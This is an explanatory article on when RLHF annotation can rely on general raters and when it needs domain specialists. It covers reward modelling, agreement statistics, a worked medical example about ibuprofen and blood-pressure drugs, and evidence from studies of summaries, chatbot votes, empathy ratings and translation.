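# Choosing annotators for RLHF: when general raters are enough and when specialists are needed

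## How human labels train a language model, and who gives them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward, and traditionally an engineer writes the rule for what earns it. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a suitable tone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning the objective from human feedback instead of from an engineered reward function.

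Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, then to text summaries. Most later work follows the pattern set by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT made the method famous. RLHF is now one part of "post-training", the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics. RLHF covers the rest, largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

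Annotators, also called raters, supply the judgements. Developers choose general raters for language skill and care, without requiring training in the subject of the answers. Specialists have professional training or a degree in that subject. Which of the two a project needs depends on how it uses their labels.

### One label, from prompt to trained model

A pair of answers from Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* shows how a preference label is made. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. Answer A is just "Paris". Answer B also names Paris, and adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers B, and that choice, stored with the prompt and both answers, is a preference label. Some interfaces also record how much better the preferred answer was, on a five-point scale that allows a tie or on the eight-point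 scale without one that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the record to one chosen and one rejected answer before training.

The label then helps to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score. To get from scores to choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives it in the standard form. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers B is

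$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the reward model currently gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 of 100 annotators would choose B. Equal scores would give 0.5. Only the difference counts: scores of 101.2 and 100.2 lead to the same 73%.

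Training compares that prediction with the annotator's choice and shifts the two scores to make that choice more probable. The strength of the shift equals the probability the model had assigned to the other outcome. Our annotator chose B, which the model had rated more likely, so the strength is only 0.27. Had she chosen A, it would have been 0.73, in the opposite direction. So when the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a mistaken label moves the scores further than a correct one does.

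In the last stage, which involves no annotators, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for the first round of training, then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs, so about 33,000 prompts gave a far larger number of comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and it carried over what the contractors tended to reward or overlook to answers that none of them had read.

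The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained it 72.4% of the time. This is about as well as could be expected, since two contractors judging the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. For contractors outside its training group, its accuracy was 69.6%. Direct Preference Optimization, a later method, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but developers still have to decide who should supply the pairs.

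The annotator who chose answer B may have known that its date, 987, was right, may have looked it up, or may have liked the fuller answer. The stored label is the same in all three cases, and the formula has no term to distinguish them.

### Helpfulness judgements and factual labels

That one choice combines two kinds of judgement. A helpfulness judgement is about how well an answer serves the person who asked, including whether it is relevant, clear, complete and suitable in tone. A factual judgement labels a claim as true or false, or an answer as containing an error.

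OpenAI's written instructions to its contractors distinguished helpfulness from truthfulness. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language, responds to the question the user meant to ask and does not ramble. A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. The contractors scored the overall quality of every answer from 1 to 7 and separately marked whether it contained made-up information, called a hallucination. They still had to weigh helpfulness and truthfulness when they ranked answers, and OpenAI changed the weights partway through, so "human preference" did not mean the same thing throughout the project. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

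One reason the two kinds call for different people comes from how RLHF began. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that giving feedback is much easier than giving a demonstration, and that evaluators need not be near-optimal performers themselves. A person can tell which of two poems she likes better without being able to write either. Lambert goes further in a lecture, describing preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. But the date in answer B is either right or wrong, and someone who neither knows the correct date nor looks it up can only guess.

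*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a philosophical basis for the same contrast. When annotators supply evidence about a factual matter, they typically need some epistemic credentials, such as first-hand knowledge, testimony or expertise. Annotators may also supply evidence about what a community believes or prefers. If developers want only to reconstruct those views, as in a poll, annotators need no special qualification, and it matters more that they are representative. Coyne's credentials are not limited to degrees, so an annotator who consults a reliable source could also qualify on factual matters.

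### Agreement and accuracy

Developers assess an annotator by comparing her labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct. Usually, a panel has settled each reference label after discussing its disagreements. Label accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that match the reference labels. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tests language models as annotators in this way, comparing their labels with those of human experts.

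Accuracy in this sense is only as good as the reference. When OpenAI screened candidates for its contractor team, it used its own researchers' judgments as the reference, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings and on flagging sensitive text. This was a sensible way to test whether a candidate judged as the researchers did, but it could not show whether the candidate would catch errors the researchers missed.

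Reference labels cost effort, so many studies report agreement instead: how often annotators give the same label to the same item. Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for errors and agree on 82. If each marks 50 answers as wrong, they would agree on 50 by chance on average, so κ is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. If each marks only 10 as wrong, they would agree on 82 by chance on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so κ is zero and the 82% agreement is no evidence that they read the answers.

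*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German on TikTok, measured agreement between an expert and crowd raters recruited through the online platform Prolific, though for yes-or-no content labels and not for RLHF. The expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels and matched its majority vote on 88.3% of them. The κ was 0.73, which implies that about 57% agreement would be expected by chance. Individual crowd raters agreed with one another much less, with an average κ of 0.47, so majority voting evidently removed much of the individual noise.

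Combining several raters' labels cannot remove an error that all the raters share. For example, three general raters might check 20 claims about tenancy law, of which six are true, eight are obviously false, and six are false in ways that only a housing lawyer would notice. If all three mark only the eight obvious ones as false, their agreement is perfect (κ = 1), but their accuracy is 70% because they missed the other six false claims. A fourth rater with the same background would miss the same six.

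In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people and language models compare answers containing planted flaws. The two model judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, agreed with each other at a κ of 0.51, while no other pair of judges exceeded 0.14. Both models rated answers of about 100 words with several minor factual errors above correct answers of about 50 words, by a clear margin. Wu and Aji attribute this to a preference for longer answers, which they consider arguably undesirable, so the two judges that agreed most may have shared a bias.

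Low agreement is also hard to interpret. On a factual question it means that somebody is wrong, but on a helpfulness judgement it may only mean that people want different things. Coyne argues that measures such as κ are unsuitable when the aim is to capture a population's preferences. OpenAI's results also give reason not to grade annotators by agreement, because a second, unscreened group of contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened team did.

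### What "expert" has meant

Many studies compare general raters with "experts", but they use the word for very different people. Wu and Aji's experts were 20 people who each held at least a master's degree, in any field, from an English-speaking country. The degree was meant to ensure that they had a good command of English. Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that the general public could understand and answer, and excluded coding and mathematics. Over a sample of 200 comparisons, the experts and crowd workers agreed at a κ of only 0.08. This does not measure a gap between specialists and general raters in the sense used here, because no specialists took part.

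OpenAI's contractors make the difference between the two groups look even smaller. Of the 19 who answered a survey, seven had a master's degree, ten had only an undergraduate degree, and none had a doctorate. By education alone, about a third of these ordinary contractors might have qualified as experts in Wu and Aji's study.

In other papers, the experts are the researchers who wrote them. They know the labelling guidelines better than anyone, so they can judge well whether an annotator has followed instructions, but that knowledge doesn't qualify them to answer a question about pharmacology. In other studies, "expert" means someone with a degree relevant to the question, and in some medical studies it means a practising physician. A result for physicians checking medical answers may not hold for graduates in general, or vice versa, so readers need to know who did the labelling in each study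 before comparing findings.

### The rule under examination

The common advice is that judging helpfulness doesn't require domain specialists, but labelling facts in a specialist field does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly assigns simple preference and fluency to crowd workers, and technical accuracy and safety to experts. It calls expert annotation non-negotiable for work such as evaluating medical advice, but notes that crowd labour with strict quality control is often the only feasible option for large preference collections.

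Some people depart from the rule by holding that general raters are enough for most preference work. They can cite InstructGPT, whose contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, but the contractors who judged that comparison were general raters too. Others would replace crowd annotators with specialists. They can cite Wu and Aji's advice to be cautious about using crowd annotators to assess language models, but this advice is weaker than their own position, and the experts in that study were not specialists in the subjects they judged.

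## Sorting a labelling task by the knowledge it demands

The common advice is hard to apply because a single choice between two answers combines several judgements. The first step is to list those judgements and ask, for each one, what would make it wrong and who could tell. Coyne similarly recommends that developers break annotation into separable dimensions and design the labelling for each one, and cites experiments in which labels for separate aspects worked better than one overall label.

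Suppose a woman types: "I take ramipril and a water tablet for my blood pressure, and my knee has ached all week. Can I take ibuprofen? Three sentences at most, please." Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure medicine. A water tablet is a diuretic, which makes the body pass more urine. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID).

The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is warm: "Poor you, a week of knee pain is miserable! Yes, ibuprofen is fine with your tablets and there's no need to check with anyone. Only long-term use is hard on the kidneys, so enjoy a few pain-free days." Answer B is plain: "Don't start ibuprofen until you have asked your doctor or pharmacist. It can make ramipril work less well, and with ramipril and a water tablet together it can damage your kidneys. Ask whether paracetamol would suit you."

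Answer A is wrong. The NHS page *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists ibuprofen among the medicines that patients on ramipril should tell their doctor about.

### Six kinds of judgement in one comparison

| The annotator's judgement | It is wrong if | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| "This answer suits the user's taste and need" | The user would have been better served by the other answer | The user, or people like her |
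| "This answer obeys the instructions" | It breaks one of them | Anyone who has read them, or their author in unclear cases |
| "The supplied source supports this claim" | The source neither states nor implies it | A careful reader of the source |
| "This claim is true", where anyone can look it up | A reliable public source contradicts it | Anyone with time to search and a sense of which sources to trust |
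| "This claim is true", where only training exposes the error | It conflicts with facts that an untrained person would not look for or could not interpret | A specialist |
| "This claim is true", where specialists disagree | Nobody can say yet, though calling the matter settled is a mistake | Several specialists, who can show where they differ |

Answer A will suit many people's taste, and a pharmacist knows no better than the woman whether she likes some sympathy before the advice. But she needs relief for her knee without coming to harm, and A meets that need only if ibuprofen is safe for her. An annotator who believes what A says about safety will sincerely judge A the more helpful answer. General raters can judge a narrower question more soundly, such as which answer has the better tone or is easier to follow, assuming both are accurate.

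Anyone can check that both answers keep to three sentences. Developers also add instructions that can greatly reduce how much an annotator needs to know. Suppose the guidelines require every answer about combining medicines to send the user to a doctor or pharmacist. An annotator can mark that Answer A breaks this rule without knowing any pharmacology, because whoever wrote the rule has already done the specialist's work. She may still need to ask the rule's author whether "ask someone if you're worried" would be enough.

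When an annotator judges whether a claim is supported, the developer provides a source, such as the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, which covers ibuprofen. There the NHS asks people on medicines for high blood pressure to tell their doctor before they start any type of ibuprofen. That contradicts A's "no need to check with anyone" and supports B's opening. The page contains nothing about kidneys, so the correct label for B's statement about kidney damage is "unsupported", even though the statement is true. A hasty annotator could also mistake the NHS's statement that paracetamol is safe to take with ibuprofen for evidence that paracetamol suits a patient on ramipril.

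An annotator who isn't given a source has to find one herself. A short search is enough to refute "no need to check with anyone", but other claims take more care. The NHS lists aspirin for pain relief on its ramipril page among the medicines to mention to a doctor, but describes a daily dose of 75 mg as safe. An annotator who overlooked the dose could conclude either that aspirin is safe with ramipril or that it isn't. She needs time and permission to leave the labelling screen to check this, but she doesn't need a pharmacy degree.

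The last claim in answer A, that only long-term use is hard on the kidneys, is harder to judge. It sounds sensible, and neither NHS page covers how long a patient takes ibuprofen. A pharmacist would notice the combination of an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID, nicknamed the "triple whammy". Medsafe (2013), New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes a study in which patients on all three had acute kidney injury at 1.31 times the rate of patients on only a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor or a related drug. The ratio was 1.82 in the first 30 days, so the extra risk was greatest in the early weeks and "a few pain-free days" is poor reassurance.

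To use Medsafe's public figures, an untrained rater would have to realise that the water tablet matters, find the right study and know what a rate ratio is. Whether checking a claim requires training therefore depends on the annotator, her search tools and how long she has. Training also helps her notice what an answer leaves out. The US label for lisinopril, another ACE inhibitor, reproduced in the drug database DrugCentral, warns of kidney damage from NSAIDs in patients who are elderly or short of fluid, or who already have weak kidneys. Answer B doesn't ask about the woman's age or kidneys, but an untrained rater could easily call it complete. Even judging completeness, which is part of judging helpfulness, can therefore require training.

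General raters can still be useful here if they recognise the limits of what they know. In a scene from HEARTe, an e-learning course on heart health, a customer asks a pharmacy assistant for ibuprofen. The assistant asks what else the customer takes, learns that she takes blood pressure tablets, and checks with the pharmacist, who suggests paracetamol. The assistant doesn't need to know the answer as long as she asks the right question and passes the case on.

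Now suppose the woman took ramipril without the water tablet. According to Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?*, the two drugs together significantly raise the risk of sudden kidney failure. But in the study that Medsafe describes, adding an NSAID to just one blood-pressure drug was not associated with a higher rate of kidney injury. The study used the records of 487,372 people taking blood-pressure drugs, followed for 5.9 years on average, according to I.M. Matters (2013), a publication of the American College of Physicians.

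These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an average over a large population can hide a danger to frail patients. Even so, two competent pharmacists might give different advice to a healthy 45-year-old who wants ibuprofen for three days. If the developer has one of them set a reference label of "true" or "false", annotators who agree with the other will lose marks. It is better to record the claim as disputed and ask annotators whether the answer conveys the uncertainty.

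### Extending a judgement, giving evidence or holding authority

A developer who knows which people have the knowledge to label a response still needs a reason to accept their label over the developer's own. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the reason differs for each.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to read. The best annotator is the one who most often decides as the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever she doesn't. Annotators who give evidence tell the designers something the designers could not settle alone, so ignoring them would be irrational. Annotators with authority bind the designers to some degree because of who they are, even if the designers think the annotators chose badly.

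Expertise qualifies a person to give evidence because it makes her label depend on the facts. The pharmacist marks A's claim about long-term use as false, but would have marked it true if the research had found the opposite. An untrained rater who finds the claim plausible would give the same label in both cases, so her label gives no information about kidneys. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a factual matter that calls for evidence, reasoning that designers are no better placed than annotators to know the answer. That is a reason for designers not to trust their own judgment, but it doesn't show that the annotators know any more. Coyne accepts that developers may exclude annotators who lack the relevant knowledge.

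Coyne compares annotators who serve as an authority to a "mini-legislature", whose standing comes from random or representative selection and from the designers' consent to be bound by its decisions. A typical user has no such authority alone, but can share in it as a member of a representative panel.

In the painkiller example, such a panel could judge whether a chatbot should send everyone with a sore knee to a doctor or explain the risk and let adults decide. Kidney injury serious enough for hospital admission or dialysis was rare in the study that I.M. Matters summarises, at about 7 cases per 10,000 person-years across all the patients. A pharmacist can say how far ibuprofen raises that risk for a particular patient, but the chatbot's policy is partly a question of values, and her degree gives her opinion no extra weight on that part. A panel of only pharmacists would have less claim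 to authority there, because it would not resemble the people who use the chatbot.

Coyne mostly leaves tone to the designers rather than the same panel, since the designers own the product and have an interest in how it addresses people. They can still use users' preferences as evidence of what customers like.

### How early RLHF projects mixed the roles

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered contractors' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) likewise defined a good summary by their own judgement. Yet when OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, it asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech for different groups. Coyne thinks this suggests the evidence role, where contractors might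 know something that the researchers don't.

OpenAI's instructions, which told contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", also didn't make clear whose standard of harm to apply. A contractor reading answer A could ask whether OpenAI would call it harmful, whether most people would, or whether ibuprofen is in fact likely to hurt this woman. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree, which is plausible, though the paper reports no experiment on it.

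At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers more freedom, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them chiefly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Coyne reads this as the evidence role, but notes that Anthropic also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which let the researchers' opinions influence the labels. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether the Sparrow chatbot had broken rules such as one against offering financial advice. Coyne counts this as evidence too, because whether a rule was broken seems objective. It could equally be extension, since the designers chose the rules and could decide what counted as financial advice.

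Some annotator roles conflict. A developer can't give a panel authority and then remove the members who disagree with its staff. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, but Coyne allows an exception when the designers want labels to follow the facts. Most of the painkiller example falls under that exception, since a developer presumably wants the answer about ibuprofen to be true, whatever its engineers believe. Disagreement shows which role an annotator has. If a pharmacist marks answer A as false and an engineer reverses the label because the answer reads well, the project is using the pharmacist to extend the engineer's judgement, even if it advertises her as an expert.

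The roles separate only partly in the example. The three-sentence limit causes no trouble, and tone causes little once raters assume that both answers are accurate. But a rater who calls answer B too cautious may believe that adults should decide such things for themselves, which is a value a panel could vote on, or may be underestimating the risk, which is a factual mistake. A developer can separate the two by having specialists estimate the risk and showing the panel their estimate before it votes on how cautious the chatbot should be.

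With separate labels, someone must also decide how much a pleasant tone should count against a false claim. Coyne concedes that splitting the task doesn't settle this, but points out that a single overall label already contains such a weighting, and in practice annotators can give factual errors little weight in their overall scores.

### How often researchers report who annotated

Readers of published papers often can't check whether the annotators suited the task. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 natural language processing (NLP) papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the field's main conferences and in one of its journals. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", then extracted the details with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they had tested on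 72 hand-coded tasks. The sample covers language research broadly, and only about 13% of the tasks are preference comparisons.

The audit sorts expertise into five categories. "High" is for annotators with specialised knowledge relevant to the task, "medium" is for people such as students in a related field, and the third is "mixed". The other two cover tasks that might need expertise but whose papers don't report it, and tasks that need no specialised knowledge. The instructions for the language model put yes-or-no preference judgements "on everyday content" in the no-expertise category, along with ratings of fluency. That is reasonable for a choice between two headlines, but a question about a sore knee also looks like everyday content, and anyone who went by the task's format could put the painkiller comparison in the same category.

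Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and the annotators' expertise for 86.5%. The second figure overstates reporting because it counts every task in the no-expertise category as reported. In the audit, that category holds 39.8% of all tasks. Papers stated a level of expertise for another 46.7% and omitted it for the remaining 13.5%, so they left it out for more than a fifth of the tasks where it could have mattered. They reported training for only 18.7% of tasks and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that even these rates may be too high, because a keyword search favours papers that emphasise their human annotation.

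Annotators with high expertise worked on 19.2% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 37.2% in 2022–2025, while crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% to 25.0%. Much of this shift may reflect harder tasks, since the share classed as needing no expertise dropped from 58.5% to 32.2%. The audit did not measure whether specialists produced better labels.

All these figures for expertise are rough. When two people coded the same task by hand, they chose the same category of expertise only 52.1% of the time, although all the coders were academics or students from the research groups behind the audit. Kunilovskaya and colleagues blame such disagreements mainly on incomplete or ambiguous descriptions in the papers. A team sorting its own task can ask the people who designed it, but should still have two people sort the judgements independently and look closely at any they place in different categories, since each may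 combine two judgements that need separate labels.

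## Helpfulness judgements: where general raters match specialists and where they differ

Once a developer has set aside the claims that need checking, someone still has to judge whether an answer is clear, complete, kind and close to what the user wanted. The common advice is to leave this to general raters. Most of the evidence for that advice compares their choices with those of a research team, whose members were rarely specialists in the subject of the answers. The evidence against it comes largely from people who specialise in the quality being judged, such as translators, writers and scholars of supportive conversation.

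### Contractors who learned the researchers' standard

The best support for general raters comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in a few dozen words. The posts came only from forums that the general public could understand, so nobody needed specialist knowledge to judge whether a summary was faithful to its post. Contractors compared two summaries at a time, and the researchers judged some of the same pairs. Of the 21 contractors who answered a survey, 12 had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification and three had a high school education.

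The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

Contractors can agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other if the researchers' own choices are noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that careful readers would settle on one summary in each pair after discussing it, and that a researcher working alone picks that summary 84% of the time. If annotators make mistakes independently, two researchers agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of pairs. A contractor who picks the better summary 90% of the time agrees with a researcher on 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 77%. The researchers' actual agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the pairs, as one would expect if many of their differences were slips. But people may also give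 way to a confident colleague during discussion, so the 95% doesn't measure accuracy.

OpenAI put a lot of work into getting this agreement. New contractors labelled a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers then held office hours for them, discussed hard cases in a chat room and fired the weakest. The 77% therefore shows that people with no special training can learn a research team's standard for everyday text, but not that the standard is right, because a contractor with different and perhaps better taste could have lost the job.

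The researchers worked so closely with their contractors because an earlier project, by Ziegler and colleagues, had produced a model whose summaries the contractors rated highly and the researchers thought fairly poor. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests that the contractors may have looked for complete information and paid little attention to how well a summary compressed it. That is partly a difference in taste. The researchers on that project agreed with one another on 60% of four-way choices, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they shared a standard only to some extent.

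Training can raise agreement considerably. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety labels, used 70 full-time crowd workers, who at first disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless response, including how correct it has to be. The researchers replaced their simple criteria and began to require 90% agreement on the batches they inspected. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The workers had learned a definition of harmlessness, which is useful if the definition is good.

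### Crowd workers chosen for their conversation

Anthropic made much less effort to teach a standard. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), its researchers spot-checked the crowd workers' writing but not their labels, guessing that people who wrote well would also be good judges of the model's answers. When the researchers later labelled about 320 pairs of answers themselves, they agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor compared with OpenAI's results.

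Part of the shortfall probably comes from the task. People have more to disagree about in an open-ended conversation than in a summary of a Reddit post, and the test set also included pairs in which the worker had to pick the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 pairs were unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

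Even so, the labels were useful. The largest reward model trained on them agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. Training on tens of thousands of labels averages out individual slips, much as a majority vote does. On a smaller scale, taking the majority choice of three OpenAI contractors raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Errors that many workers share remain, such as the Anthropic workers' frequent preference for answers with broken web links.

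### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, relies on volunteers. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site opened in May 2023 and later became LMArena. It had collected more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

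To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, randomly sampled 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two "experts", both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They were told to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Visitors agreed with them on 73% to 83% of contests. The students agreed with each other on 90% of contests against Llama-2-13B and 79% against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

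Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but GPT-4-Turbo usually won, so much of the agreement could be chance. The paper gives the share of contests each group awarded to GPT-4-Turbo, which lets readers roughly correct for chance if they ignore ties.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
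| Llama-2-13B | Visitors and student 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Visitors and student 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two students | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitors and student 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitors and student 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two students | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

With so few contests, each κ could easily be off by 0.1 or more. But in the contests against Llama-2-13B, the visitors agreed with the first student no more often than chance would predict, while the two students agreed moderately well with each other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students also spent several minutes checking each pair, so the gap may reflect their instructions as much as their education. The gap disappears in the contests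 against GPT-3.5-Turbo, where both students agreed better with the visitors than with each other.

The overall win rates are more reassuring than the agreement on individual votes. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81% of its contests with Llama-2-13B and 76% of those with GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the students preferred it in 83% to 89%. General raters picked the right winner but understated its lead. That is good enough for a leaderboard, which only has to rank models. Training a reward model requires more of the labels, because the model must learn what makes one answer to a prompt better than another.

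All these results are from 2020 to 2024, and developers have since replaced the models many times. Better models make the judgement harder. At OpenAI, agreement between contractors and researchers ranged from about 85%, for the best contractors on the easiest comparisons, to 65% for the weakest on the hardest. At Anthropic, the reward model became less accurate when both answers had high scores. One of several explanations Bai and colleagues offer is that telling sophisticated answers apart takes more ability. If so, the older figures probably overstate how well general raters can judge current models' answers.

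Individual ratings of newer assistants are also noisy. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 answers on how well they supported the user's agency. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which resembles κ but works for any number of raters. Agreement between one worker and the mean of the others averaged only 0.32, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' mean was 0.58. When o3 and the workers differed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and they suggested that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or time. If the problem was time, the remedy is slower, better-paid work, since specialists in a hurry might do no better.

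### Warmth and dismissal in supportive conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares expert and crowd worker ratings of empathy in 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the study did not directly test ratings of chatbots. The three experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They answered the same 21 questions as the crowd workers, with the same instructions.

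Agreement varies greatly by question. The table reports it as weighted κ, which counts large disagreements on a rating scale more heavily than small ones. The middle column shows the median κ across the three pairs of experts, and the last column shows κ between the crowd's average rating and the experts' median rating.

| What the raters judged | Experts with one another | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|
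| Whether the reply was relevant | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Whether it was easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Whether it expressed warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Whether it explored the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Whether it would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Whether it gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Whether it dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |

On relevance, ease of reading and warmth, the crowd matched the experts at least as well as the experts matched one another. A developer who wants labels for those qualities would gain little by hiring a professor of communication. On most other questions the crowd did much worse, and its median κ with the experts over all 21 was 0.33, against 0.58 among the experts. (The paper's discussion gives the crowd's median as 0.20, but the values in its table have a median of 0.33.)

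The crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts read this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of four crowd workers who commented on it, one agreed with the experts. The other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding.

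This kind of reversal was common. Among 50 conversations about problems at work, Kumar and colleagues looked at those where the experts found the reply dismissive. In 48% of these, at least one crowd worker found the same reply validating or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% grows with the number of people who rate each conversation, so it overstates the error rate of a single rater. With three independent raters per conversation (the median), an error rate of about 20% each would produce this figure (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). Still, if a fifth of dismissive replies are labeled supportive, a reward model will learn to score such replies too highly.

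Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers gave supporters credit for good intentions, while the experts judged the words. The workers may also have made less effort. A little training did not close the gap. Workers who judged whether a reply explored the person's feelings, a fairly concrete question, had practised for up to an hour, but their κ with the experts was still only 0.51. Averaging several workers' ratings did not bring the crowd up to the experts' level either.

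The experts' agreement with each other is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts would be. All three co-authored the paper, and two had worked together on what good support looks like, so they may share opinions as well as skill.

### Translation and fiction

Translation gives a clearer comparison, because crowd workers and professionals have scored the same texts on the same scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly evaluation of machine translation. The English to German translations came from seven machine systems and three human translators, and the Chinese to English translations came from eight systems and two human translators. Raters were native speakers of the target language and did not know which translations were human. They scored each segment from 0 (nonsense)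 to 6 (perfect) with the source text beside it.

For German, the crowd and the professionals gave the best human translation similar scores, 5.31 and 5.16 respectively, but the crowd gave the worst machine translation 4.85 while the professionals gave it 3.32. The gap between these two translations was therefore 0.46 points for the crowd and 1.84 for the professionals. For Chinese, the professionals ranked the two human translations highest out of ten, while the crowd ranked a machine translation first and the human translations second and seventh.

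The crowd workers evidently overlooked faults that the professionals saw. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reports the same result from an earlier project in 11 languages, in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little when asked to edit them. But careless rating also brings scores closer together, so we can't tell from these figures whether the crowd workers lacked training or effort.

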